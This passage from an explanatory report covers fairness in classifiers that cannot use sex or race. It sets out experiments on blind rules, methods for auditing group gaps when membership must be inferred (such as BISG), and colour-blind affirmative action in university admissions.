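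Under a linear rule, men's six-year lead in experience gives them a higher average score, and only hair length can offset it. To bring the covariance to zero, the rule must give 9.7 units of hair length the same weight as six years of experience. A woman with 12 years' experience and hair of length 5 then scores below a man with 7 years' experience and hair of length 15.

The trained rule hired women at 105% of the men's rate but disadvantaged the experienced short-haired women described earlier. Past hiring in these data depended on experience alone, so a model trained on all the attributes should give hair and sex almost no weight. With train then mask, masking sex would therefore change very little. The experienced short-haired women would still be hired, and the gap in hiring rates would remain.

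### Graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university over 11 years. The records gave each applicant's gender, country of origin, research interests and test scores, and a faculty judgement of whether the applicant was above the bar. Because men's and women's admission rates were within a percentage point of each other, the researchers created a gap by changing the labels of 25% of the admitted women to "not admitted".

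They held out half the records for testing and trained a blind model with Zafar and colleagues' method. The other features revealed little about gender. A model predicting gender from them reached an AUC of 0.59, meaning it assigned a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being female than a randomly chosen man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The fairness requirement turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women. All five women had features more typical of male applicants, which makes them masked candidates as the theory defines them. Many of the newly admitted students were men whose features resembled women's. Most of the changes affected people close to the admission threshold, as the theory predicts.

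Five women is a small number, and most of the new rejections were of men. But the requirement was meant to repair damage that the researchers had done only to women's records. A rule that used gender could have undone that damage almost exactly. The researchers had removed the admission label from a random quarter of the admitted women, so a woman's recorded chance of admission was three-quarters of her true chance. Lowering the women's threshold from 50% to 37.5% would have restored the original standard. Without access to gender, the rule had to spread its correction over everyone whose other recorded attributes resembled those of women or men.

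The blind method could also make only a small correction. Without the requirement, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's, and it could raise that figure to 77.6% at most. Separate thresholds for men and women did only slightly better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3%, but they could bring the figure close to 100% while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Five public datasets

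The same researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets, this time without adding any bias. In the table, each pair of rates lists the protected group first, which is women in the Income and Credit data and married people in the other three. The ratio is the first rate divided by the second. Lipton and colleagues set the group thresholds to match the blind method's accuracy.

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Rates before | Rates, blind | Ratio before | Ratio, blind | Ratio, group thresholds |
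|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | earns over $50,000 | 8%, 25% | 7%, 24% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | subscribes | 3%, 4% | 3%, 3% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit | defaults on a credit card | 10%, 12% | 21%, 25% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees | leaves the job | 8%, 12% | 8%, 11% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers | leaves the company | 15%, 30% | 16%, 19% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The blind method worsened the ratio on two of the five datasets. In the Income data, both groups' rates fell by one percentage point and the gap between them did not change. In the Credit data, both rates doubled and accuracy dropped from 82% to 74%. The method did better on the Customers data, where nearly all the improvement came from a lower rate for the unprotected group.

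Hiding S doesn't explain all of this. The Income data are the Adult census records, which identify some people as husbands or wives, so a good blind rule should be able to tell men from women fairly well. The failure there more likely comes from using average scores in place of selection rates. Lipton and colleagues tested only this one blind method, and they say its approximations limit what it can achieve. Their theorem on accuracy covers every blind rule, but these experiments don't show how large the loss would be with a better one.

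### Comparing the best rules, and rules with no requirement

*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) avoids this problem by computing the most accurate classifier at each tolerance, with and without S. With S, enforcing most single fairness criteria reduced accuracy only slightly, even at exact parity. Without S, accuracy fell clearly, but by amounts that depended on the data. FAUST, the 2026 optimal-transport method, had equally uneven results on data about law students and communities.

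Other recent work seems to point the opposite way. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared ordinary models trained with and without S on US census data and Swiss employment records, with over three million people in the largest dataset. Deleting S sometimes raised accuracy and never reduced it by as much as 1%. The gap in selection rates shrank by 15% to 80%.

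One of their examples uses only education and sex to predict whether New Yorkers earn at least $50,000. The model that used sex required an associate's degree for men and a master's for women. Without sex as an input, the threshold was a bachelor's degree for everyone. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%. Men's selection rate fell from 48% to 39%, while women's rose from 21% to 45%.

The large gap in the first model comes partly from how logistic regression uses a group label. The label lowers every woman's log-odds by the same amount, and a shift that lowers a 95% chance to 90% also lowers a 68% chance to 50%. The drop in probability is therefore largest near the usual threshold, where it changes the most decisions.

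Höltgen and Oliver also approximated an Austrian system for allocating job training. The system was to exclude people at high risk of long-term unemployment, and it used gender to estimate that risk. On the Swiss records, removing gender from a tree-based model lowered women's exclusion rate from 8.3% to 6.1% and raised men's from 3.9% to 4.5%. The AUC for predicting employment fell slightly, from 0.700 to 0.697.

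These results don't conflict with the accuracy theorem, because neither model had to meet a parity requirement and Höltgen and Oliver did not compare them with group thresholds. The results fit the theory well, since reversing decisions near the threshold reduces accuracy only slightly but can change a group's selection rate substantially. They weaken the common assumption that a model needs S to be accurate. A designer who would accept a smaller gap, and doesn't need to guarantee any particular tolerance, may get it by deleting S without rewarding anyone for looking like a member of the other group.

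Deleting S leaves most of the gap between groups in place when the remaining features include strong proxies for S. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports that deleting S outperformed explicit fairness interventions on synthetic loan data, but warns that real lending data may contain stronger proxies.

### Counting whose decisions change

Group averages don't show which individuals a method affects. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary model on each of five datasets, applied five methods for demographic parity, and listed the people for whom each method changed the decision. They tuned the methods to similar accuracy and fairness where they could. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them.

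That figure overstates the disagreement in some cases. On one credit dataset, one method changed only 0.4% of decisions while another changed 18%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2% even if the second method had changed every decision the first did. On Adult, the methods changed more similar numbers of decisions, so the low overlap is harder to explain this way. Krco and colleagues also trained each method ten times.

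| Method, on Adult | Decisions changed per run, on average | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted classification (Agarwal and colleagues) | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| Fair representation of the features | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reversing the least certain decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |

Group thresholds changed the fewest decisions, and almost always the same ones from run to run. Under reweighted classification, hardly anyone's decision changed in every run, so whether a particular person gained or lost depended largely on the run. On the COMPAS data, however, the same method changed 31% of decisions, nearly all of them in every run.

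On Adult, more than 37% of the decisions that reweighting changed went against its purpose, by refusing women or selecting men. For the fair representation method, the figure was over 15%. Under the theory, we would expect a blind rule to make changes like these, but the experiment doesn't isolate blindness as the cause. The setup allowed methods to read S at decision time, and reweighting replaces the original model instead of adjusting it, which would alter some decisions even with no fairness requirement.

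The methods also selected different proportions of people. On Adult, one selected about 17% of each sex and another about 9%, with similar scores for accuracy and fairness. The designer's choice of method can therefore determine whether a woman near the threshold is selected. Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, found that most of the models they adjusted for fairness left members of the disadvantaged group worse off than the unadjusted models did, although the effects varied between domains.

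### Networks that learn to recognise sex

A neural network can behave as if it had an explicit membership model without having one. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks on celebrity photographs to predict labels such as "smiling" or "young". For each of 72 combinations of a target and a sensitive attribute, they trained 12 networks, enforcing demographic parity more strongly in each, and then tried to predict the sensitive attribute from each network's last internal layer.

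Stronger pressure was associated with better recovery of the attribute in 71 of the 72 combinations, and the association was statistically significant in 62. When the networks predicted "attractive" and S was sex, recovery improved by more than eight percentage points to 98%. The networks met the requirement by separating men from women more sharply, which let them apply a different standard to each. The researchers do not expect the same result from methods that train a network's internal features to carry no information about S.

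Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that did this openly. It had one output f(x) for the target and another, g(x), for sex, and it combined them as

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

The sum collapses into a single output, so the finished network looks like an ordinary one. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, it reproduced the decisions of a parity-trained network about as closely as a retrained copy of that network did. When the researchers replaced each person's g(x) with a typical value for the other sex, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% between retrained copies. Few decisions changed for "smiling", where training had reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 points.

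The substitution changes a number in a reconstructed model, not the photograph. Because retrained copies disagree with each other, nobody can prove that sex decided any one person's outcome. The substitution still provides strong evidence about the networks' overall behaviour.

Photographs are also close to the extreme case in which x reveals S completely and hiding S barely lowers accuracy. With 80% of the gap in "attractive" predictions removed, the two-output network was 77.0% accurate, compared with 77.2% for group thresholds that used recorded sex. Few people are masked in such data. The admissions records revealed little about S, with an AUC of 0.59, and hiding S prevented the method from closing most of the gap.

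### What benchmark data leave out

The people in the Adult data did not apply for anything, so a woman whom a model "selects" by predicting that she earns more than $50,000 gains nothing from the prediction. In the Credit data, selection means a predicted default, so the doubling of both groups' rates under the blind method would be bad for both. Counts of changed decisions show how a method redistributes predictions, but we can treat them as gains and losses only if we imagine a decision that follows from each prediction and trust the recorded outcome. Benchmarks also supply an outcome for every person, whereas a real lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

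Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, point out that tests on a fixed dataset do not measure how people respond once an organisation deploys a model. In their example, from the admissions study, a blind rule trained to admit more women will favour subfields of computer science that already attract them, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise male-dominated ones such as machine learning. Women who apply in machine learning, where they are scarcest, then face a stricter standard. Future applicants who learn of this have a reason to avoid the field, so the rule could entrench the imbalance it was meant to reduce.

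The incentive is strongest for features that applicants can easily change. Naming a different research interest on a form is far easier than changing country of origin. If enough men started naming the favoured subfield, it would stop distinguishing women from men, and the rule would lose the parity it achieved on the old data.

Group-specific thresholds avoid this problem because they don't reward an irrelevant feature. The usual objection, which Divol and Gaucher also raise, is that the law may forbid using S, or S may be missing at decision time. Lohaus and colleagues cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the US federal law on employment discrimination. The amendment explicitly bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. They add that EU law leaves more room for such corrections.

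Lohaus and colleagues give reasons to think the legal half of this reply is weak. They argue that disparate treatment can rest on inferred sex or race as well as on a recorded label, and that the relevant legal tests depend on a system's systematic behaviour. They conclude that if a blind network behaves like one that openly shifts the cutoff by inferred sex, it is likely to be unlawful in the same circumstances. They want legislators to permit fairness methods explicitly. On that view, an employer who chooses a blind rule to stay within the law accepts its side effects on masked candidates and may still not get legal protection.

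When applicants have not stated their group, the designer cannot set separate thresholds and has to choose among blind rules and decide which proxies those rules may use. Excluding research interests from the admissions model would remove applicants' incentive to avoid machine learning, but it would also make gender even harder to predict, so the rule could do even less to close the gap.

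## Statistical studies: when membership must be inferred

The experiments so far used records of each person's sex or race, which many auditors don't have. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, point out that US mortgage lenders are allowed to collect applicants' race, but credit card, car loan and student loan lenders are not. Health plans also lack this information for most patients. Auditors in these fields therefore have to infer it.

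### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with census figures on places. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group) · P(surname | group) · P(address | group).

The auditor works out the right-hand side for each group and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

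In an invented city with 80,000 white and 20,000 Black residents, one surname belongs to 0.1% of the white residents (80 people) and 0.5% of the Black residents (100 people). One neighbourhood is home to 2% of the white residents and 10% of the Black residents. BISG therefore estimates that 1.6 white people and 10 Black people with that surname live there, and gives each of them an 86% chance of being Black. The surname or the address alone would give only 56%.

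Multiplying the two clues assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. If white people with this surname were as likely to live in the neighbourhood as Black people with it, perhaps because many belong to mixed families, the neighbourhood would have eight white people with the name, not 1.6. The true chance would then be 56%, the same as from the surname alone.

Even a correct probability can lead to a wrong guess about an individual. In an illustration from Kallus and colleagues, people called Jones in one ZIP code are 47% white and 31% Asian or Pacific Islander, so guessing "white" would be wrong more often than right. In the invented city, a Black resident whose surname and neighbourhood are each five times more common among white people than among Black people gets an estimated 1% chance of being Black. She is a masked candidate, but here the audit misclassifies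 her as white.

### Two ways to estimate a gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses two ways to estimate the demographic parity gap from such probabilities. The usual way assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cutoff of at least 50%, and leaves out everyone else. The alternative splits each person between the groups, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

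The table applies both methods to two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The first has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and the second has the reverse. The auditor knows these shares and sees who got a loan, but doesn't know any applicant's group. The first two policies are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third was added for this report. Gaps are A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

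| Lender's policy | First neighbourhood: A, B approved | Second neighbourhood: A, B approved | True gap | Estimate by likeliest group | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B in each neighbourhood | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A in each neighbourhood | 80%, 60% | 70%, 50% | 24 | 18 | 7 |

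Under the first policy, the only members of B who get loans are the 30 who live in the first neighbourhood, and the likeliest-group method counts them as members of A. It also counts the only refused members of A, the 30 in the second neighbourhood, as members of B. These errors make the gap look two and a half times as large as it is.

Higher approval rates in neighbourhoods where A is more common inflate the likeliest-group estimate. Differences in approval rates between A and B within a neighbourhood inflate it further if the lender favours B, and shrink it if the lender favours A. Under the third policy, approval rates differ little between neighbourhoods and the lender favours A, so the estimate is too low.

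The weighted estimate is open only to the second kind of error. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, its error for the selection rate of group u is

−E[Cov(1{S = u}, selected | Z)] / P(S = u),

where Z stands for the proxies and 1{S = u} is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is zero if people with the same proxies have the same chance of selection whatever their group. If the lender favours A among people with the same proxies, the weighted estimate is too low. It therefore understates exactly the kind of direct discrimination that a regulator would most want to find.

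Chen and colleagues tested both methods on public mortgage records, using only location to infer race. The likeliest-group method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff. The weighted method tended to understate it. The cutoff can have a large effect because it also determines who is left out. In the example above, any cutoff of 70% or more would exclude everyone.

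These results are more encouraging for a company that audits its own blind rule. A blind rule gives people with the same x the same decision, so if the company infers membership from all of x, the covariance is zero. The weighted estimate of the demographic parity gap is then correct in a large sample if the membership probabilities are right. An outside auditor who has only surnames and addresses can't rely on this, because neighbours with the same surname may have different incomes, and incomes may differ between groups. Equal opportunity is harder to audit, even for the company, because the mix of groups among creditworthy people with a given profile may differ from the mix among everyone with that profile.

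### Why the data may give only a range

Kallus and colleagues study an auditor with two separate files, one linking proxies to decisions and outcomes and the other linking proxies to group membership. They prove that, because neither file links membership to decisions, the auditor generally cannot determine the true gap between groups, however large the files are. They also derive the narrowest range of gaps consistent with both files.

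The third policy shows how wide this range can be. The auditor sees 74 approvals in the first neighbourhood, of which between 44 and 70 could have gone to members of A, and 56 in the second, of which between 0 and 30 could have. A's approval rate could therefore be as low as 44%, with B's at 86%, or as high as 100%, with B's at 30%. The true gap is 24 points, but the auditor can only tell that it lies between 42 points in B's favour and 70 points in A's.

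Better proxies narrow the range. If the neighbourhoods were 95% and 5% A, the same numbers of approvals would put the gap between 8 and 28 points, enough to prove that A has the higher approval rate. The range also shrinks when the proxies predict the decisions well. Under the first policy, everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, so the auditor can work out the 40-point gap exactly.

Kallus and colleagues conclude that a single estimate of disparity is misleading unless the auditor can defend strong assumptions. That seems right for an outside audit with weak proxies. A range that includes zero will disappoint a regulator, but a single estimate from the same data would only hide the uncertainty.

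### What a small labelled sample adds

Organisations can often learn the true group of a few people through a voluntary survey or by matching their files to public records. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use such a sample to narrow the range. They compare the weighted estimate with a second one, the slope of a line that predicts decisions from each person's probability of belonging to A. Under the third policy, approval rises from 56% to 74% as this probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The slope is 0.18/0.4, so the second estimate of the gap is 45 points. The true gap of 24 points lies between this and the weighted estimate of 7.

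The two estimates are sure to bracket the truth if two conditions hold:

- among people with the same estimated probability, actual members of A do better on average;
- within each actual group, people who look more like members of A do better on average.

The estimates also bracket the true gap if both relationships are reversed. The second policy breaks the first condition because the lender favours B within each neighbourhood. The estimates are then 18 and 115 points, both above the true gap of 10. Checking these conditions requires some true labels, which the small sample provides.

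Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter records from six US states where voters report their race. They trained a model to predict who voted in 2016 and measured its gaps between Black and other voters. In each state they used 150,000 people but gave the method the race of only 1,500. Their ranges contained the true gap every time, allowing for sampling error. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than the ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method, which consistently ran from −50 to +50 points. Part of this advantage comes from knowing those 1,500 people's race, since the older method assumes no one has linked membership to decisions.

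The same idea works in training. The designer limits the upper estimate of the gap for the whole dataset and uses the labelled sample to make sure the two conditions hold. On the Florida voter data, the unconstrained model had gaps of 21 to 29 points, depending on the criterion. Models trained with the new method met the target in all 12 tests. Models trained on the labelled people alone never met it, and two earlier methods together met it once. On the COMPAS data, with labels for 10% of defendants, the new method met the target in 34 of 36 tests. It was usually about as accurate as the other methods, although all of them lost accuracy quickly on the voter data as the target became stricter.

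A labelled sample that is too small to train on directly can still be large enough to check two conditions. In simulations with 50 features, training only on the labelled people missed the target even with 10,000 of them. But the finished model is still a blind rule, so meeting the target doesn't protect masked candidates from the reversals described earlier.

### Guarding against the worst case

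Bharti, Yi and Sulam, in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, have no linked records, but they have a model that guesses each person's group and they know how often it errs in each direction. From this they calculate the largest possible gap in true positive rates (which equal opportunity compares) and in false positive rates (which predictive equality compares).

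For example, suppose a hospital's model classifies 500 patients with a disease as men and 500 as women, and a diagnostic tool detects 400 cases in each group. Suppose also that 20 patients in each group are misclassified. In the worst case, the tool missed all 20 women classified as men and detected all 20 men classified as women. It would then have detected 420 of 500 cases in men and 380 of 500 in women, a gap of eight percentage points, even though the detection rates for the model's two groups are equal.

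If the errors run mostly in one direction, equalising the guessed groups no longer gives the best protection. Suppose 40 of the 500 guessed men are women and all the guessed women are women. With 400 detections in each guessed group, the real gap could be as much as 13 points in men's favour but only three in women's. Detecting a somewhat larger share of cases among the guessed women would make the largest possible gap about eight points in either direction. The theory section showed that equalising guessed groups can leave the real groups unequal. Bharti and colleagues show how to choose a safer target when the real gap can't be measured.

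They tested this on 224,316 chest X-rays, with a model that guessed patients' sex wrongly 2.3% of the time. Their correction lowered the largest possible gap in true positive rates from about 10 percentage points to 6, with a small loss of accuracy. Simply equalising rates across the guessed sexes produced a smaller actual gap but a weaker guarantee, and a hospital without records of sex could not have known that the actual gap was smaller.

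The guarantee requires fairly accurate guesses of group membership. In Californian data on public health insurance, the guarantee failed for false positive rates because there were so few false positives that errors in guessing sex could outnumber them. The correction assigns a probability of a positive result to each combination of guessed sex and original decision, so a woman misclassified as a man gets the men's probability. The worst-case calculation accounts for such errors in aggregate but does not correct her individual decision.

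### Estimating shares instead of classifying people

To estimate a gap, an auditor needs to know how many members of each group were accepted and refused, but not who they were. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses methods that estimate group shares directly.

One of these methods uses a model's known error rates to correct its group counts, without identifying which people it mislabeled. Suppose a model labels 80% of men correctly but also labels 20% of women as men. If it labels 620 of 1,000 accepted applicants as men, the true share of men, m, must satisfy 0.8m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.62, so m is 0.7 and there are 700 men. If it labels 500 of 1,000 refused applicants as men, the true number is also 500. Men's acceptance rate is then 58.3% and women's is 37.5%, a gap of about 21 points. Using the model's labels without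 correction would have given a gap of about 12 points.

SLD, the method that did best overall, starts with each person's estimated probability of belonging to a group. It averages these to estimate the group's share, adjusts each probability to fit that share, and repeats until the share stops changing. Fabris and colleagues compared it with the two older methods on the Adult, COMPAS and credit-card data. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points. In the "matched" tests, the audited data had the same mix of groups and decisions as the data used to train the group model, while in the "shifted" tests the researchers changed the mix in the audited data.

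| Dataset | Matched: likeliest group | Matched: weighted | Matched: SLD | Shifted: likeliest group | Shifted: weighted | Shifted: SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 12.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 38.2 | 29.9 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (race) | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 54.1 | 33.7 | 16.9 |
| Credit card (sex) | 17.7 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 34.5 | 32.5 | 19.0 |

The weighted method was the most accurate of the three when the populations matched. This fits Chen and colleagues' theory, because the group model used the same features as the rule under audit. The method failed badly when the mix changed, because its probabilities were then wrong. These shifts were extreme (the true gap on Adult ranged from −70 to +90 points), so errors should be smaller in an ordinary audit. But SLD's errors of 17 and 19 points would be far too large to check a tolerance of five points.

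The researchers repeated the shifted tests on a decision tree that they had trained for demographic parity using S but ran without it, and they found the same pattern. A company that trains a blind rule on labelled records and then monitors it without labels could therefore misjudge the gap if its applicants change.

### Noisy labels and no labels

Some designers skip estimating the gap and train a rule on whatever labels they have, or on none. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers: two ordinary ones, seven standard fairness methods, three designed for unreliable labels and two that use no group labels. They trained each on four datasets, covering public health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. They then flipped people's recorded sex at random, with probabilities from 10%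 to 90%, and measured fairness by true sex.

On three of the four datasets, one of the label-free methods, adversarially reweighted learning, was about as fair as the methods that used labels. It trains a second network to find regions of the data where the classifier makes many errors, and gives more weight to the people in those regions. The methods designed for noisy labels were not consistently better than the standard ones, and two of them had poor accuracy.

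These results support label-free methods less strongly than they seem to. The label-free methods were both stable and fair on the law school and hospital data, but ordinary classifiers were already roughly fair on those datasets. Most methods stayed fair even when the sex labels were flipped half the time and so contained no information about sex, which means the labels can't have contributed much to that fairness. The fairness measure also averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, so a gap that favours women in one can cancel a gap that favours men in the other. Random flips spread mistakes evenly, whereas inference from names or features concentrates them among particular kinds of people. Ghosh and colleagues caution that an organisation still needs good group labels to test a label-free method and to monitor it after deployment.

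Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, apply the fairness requirement only to people whose group their model can infer with little uncertainty. They reason that it is hard for a classifier to discriminate against people whose group is unclear. Across five datasets, this method gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than using every inferred label, and in most cases better than using the true labels.

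The reasoning partly agrees with the theory of blind rules, in which a profile that reveals nothing about membership gets no correction under demographic parity. But an inference with low uncertainty can still be wrong. A woman with a typically male profile may be confidently misclassified, and the requirement then counts her as a man. The requirement excludes a woman whose profile is ambiguous. Fairness among the people who are easiest to classify is therefore little evidence of how either woman fares.

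In more recent work, *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) train one model to divide people into groups and a separate classifier for each group, rather than seeking parity between known groups. They look for a division in which each group's classifier makes no more errors on its members than a single shared classifier or any other group's classifier would. They report better results than methods that split people by recorded attributes, and argue that sex or race alone misses much of the variation between people.

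This approach suits medicine, where lowering accuracy to equalise rates could harm patients. It also avoids dividing the data by every combination of sex, race and age, which can leave too few people in each group to train on. But the groups it finds need not correspond to men and women, so the method's criterion can be met even if women are selected at half the rate of men. The guarantee also holds only on average within each learned group, so some members may do worse than under the shared classifier.

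### Privacy against certainty

Keeping no record of S protects people from leaks and misuse, but inference undoes some of that protection. BISG assigns everyone on file a probability of belonging to each racial group, whether or not they agreed to it. Fabris and colleagues note that its designers meant it to measure gaps in health care across whole populations, but that others later used it to identify individuals whom car lenders might owe compensation. A Black borrower whose surname and address are atypical of Black borrowers could miss that compensation because of the inference. Fabris and colleagues also warn that assigning someone a gender can itself do harm, especially to people who don't fit the expected categories.

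Estimating group shares reduces this conflict. In their tests, a version of the corrected count estimated shares well even when the underlying model classified individuals worse than chance. That makes the tool less useful for profiling, but it is not a formal privacy guarantee. One method, SLD, however, somewhat improved the guesses about individuals as well as the totals.

Collecting race from a small sample is better than either recording everyone's race or relying on inference alone. In the voter tests, knowing the race of 1,500 people replaced a nearly useless range with one that almost always showed which group was ahead. Only those people had to disclose anything, and they could do so to a third party. But the sample can be skewed by who agrees to answer. When Fabris and colleagues skewed the labelled sample to imitate uneven response rates, SLD's average error was 8 points on Adult,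 16 on COMPAS and 17 on the credit-card data. People who withhold their race because they expect discrimination are missing from such a sample, and auditors still have to infer their group from names and addresses.

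## Observation: university admissions after bans on using race

University admissions are the longest-observed case of organisations pursuing a diversity goal without using group membership. California's public universities have admitted students this way since the class that entered in 1998, and nearly all US colleges have done so since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2023. No law requires these colleges to reach parity. Many of them wanted a racially diverse class and had been getting one by giving an explicit advantage to under-represented minority applicants, mainly Black, Hispanic and Native American students. The bans ended that advantage but did not stop colleges from wanting a diverse class.

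Because a college has a limited number of places, a target for the racial make-up of its class also fixes the gap in admission rates between groups. Suppose 400 Black and 600 white applicants compete for 250 places. If the college wants 20% of the class to be Black, it has to admit 50 Black applicants (12.5%) and 200 white applicants (33.3%), which amounts to demographic parity with a tolerance of about 21 percentage points.

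### Drawing lots instead of reading race

*Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?* (Chan and Eyster, 2000) models a college that cares about the quality and diversity of its class. If the college can see group membership, it picks the best-qualified candidates from each group. If it can't, its preferred rule selects partly at random, so it generally doesn't pick the best candidates from either group.

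The reason is easiest to see when the college knows only applicants' test scores. With a fixed number of places, only one cutoff fills the class exactly, so the college can't move the cutoff to make the class more diverse. To increase diversity, it has to weaken the link between scores and admission. If it also won't give a lower scorer a better chance than a higher scorer, it can admit everyone above a high cutoff, reject everyone below a low one, and draw lots among the rest. Chan and Eyster show that no other blind rule with that restriction gives a higher average score for the same diversity.

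Chan and Eyster's college decides for itself how much quality to give up for a little more diversity, whereas the bank in the theory sections had to meet a given tolerance. In effect, the college fixes the multiplier λ and lets the gap adjust. Under a ban, it must give up more quality for the same gain in diversity, so it accepts less diversity.

Chan and Eyster find that a ban always reduces diversity. Average quality can rise or fall, because the college admits fewer low-scoring minority applicants but may select the rest less carefully. Even when a total ban raises average quality, a partial ban may raise it more, presumably because a college that can still use race to some extent has less need to randomise.

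### When lower scores beat higher ones

Ray and Sethi (2009), in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, drop the restriction that a higher score must never hurt. They prove that, under very weak conditions, the blind rule with the highest average score must then admit some people while rejecting others who scored higher. The rule admits an applicant if

score + μ · P(Black | score) > cutoff,

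where μ is the price the college puts on diversity. A lower score counts against an applicant as a measure of merit, but can count in the applicant's favour as a sign of group membership.

The pool of 400 Black and 600 white applicants is a scaled-up version of Ray and Sethi's example. In their example, white applicants score 1.6 on average and Black applicants 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in each group.

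| Policy | Scores admitted | Black share of class | Mean score, all admitted | Mean, Black | Mean, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | above 1.76 | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Reads race | Black above 0.81, white above 1.90 | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Blind, highest average | 0.07 to 0.30, and above 1.94 | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Blind, with lottery | above 2.13, and 14% of those from −0.92 to 2.13 | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

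The third policy admits about 50 Black applicants from the low band and rejects about 133 who scored higher, between 0.30 and 1.94. At least those near the top of that range, where most applicants are white, are masked candidates. About 11 white applicants get in through the low band. The lottery departs from score order less obviously, but more than 800 of the 1,000 applicants enter a draw for about 115 places.

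Both blind policies also widen the gap in mean scores between Black and white students on campus, from about 1.2 when the college considers race to at least 2.0 when it doesn't. Ray and Sethi point out that colleges often defend affirmative action as a way to break down stereotypes, and that a wider gap in scores could strengthen those stereotypes.

The example overstates the likely size of these effects. Its groups are more than two standard deviations apart, whereas minority and other applicants to the University of California before its ban were about one standard deviation apart on the SAT maths test. Real colleges also know more about applicants than one score, so they don't have to use the score as the proxy.

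A college also could not announce such a rule, because an applicant heading for a score of 1.0 would do better by deliberately getting 0.2. Ray and Sethi suggest recruiting instead from two separate pools, one of elite high schools with high scores and one of largely segregated schools with lower scores. Within each pool, a higher score would still help. By then, California and Texas were already guaranteeing university places to the top students at every high school, which works in a similar way. Two studies found that some Texas students responded strategically by moving to weaker high schools after the guarantee began.

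### Ranking applicants on merit and resemblance

The economists Fryer, Loury and Yuret extend the analysis to colleges that see many traits. In their account, published in 2008, a blind college ranks applicants by

β(x) + θγ(x),

where β(x) is the applicant's predicted performance, γ(x) is the predicted probability that the applicant belongs to the minority group, and θ is the value the college places on diversity.

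This is the blind parity rule in another notation. That rule selects a person if η(x) > c + λν(x). Writing γ(x) for P(S = 0 | x), the chance of belonging to the disadvantaged group, and moving the terms around gives

η(x) + θγ(x) > c + λ/P(S = 1), with θ = λ/[P(S = 1)P(S = 0)].

Admissions differs from lending only in that predicted performance replaces the chance of repaying a loan and that the number of places sets the cutoff.

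The formula also shows how blindness changes the weight on each trait. A test score that predicts good performance but is typically higher among white applicants gains weight through β and loses some through γ. A family background that does little to predict performance can gain weight purely because it predicts race. A late draft of *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006) describes colleges as shifting weight from academic traits to social traits that stand in for race.

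They estimated how much that shift lowers student quality, measured by predicted class rank, in a simulation on students who had entered seven selective colleges in 1989. Compared with the best rule that uses race, the best blind rule lowered quality by about as much as ignoring standardised test scores would. An earlier version of the work, *Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2003), reported that blind affirmative action lowered quality four to five times as much as the explicit kind. Such a ratio can be large simply because the explicit kind lowers quality very little, so the later comparison with ignoring test scores is easier to interpret.

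Fryer and colleagues acknowledge a selection problem: their data include only students who were admitted and enrolled, whereas an admissions rule applies to all applicants, most of whom a selective college rejects. Students who got in with low test scores probably had other strengths that the data don't record, which would make test scores look less useful among entrants than among applicants. "As costly as ignoring test scores" may therefore mean a smaller loss in these data than it would in an applicant pool.

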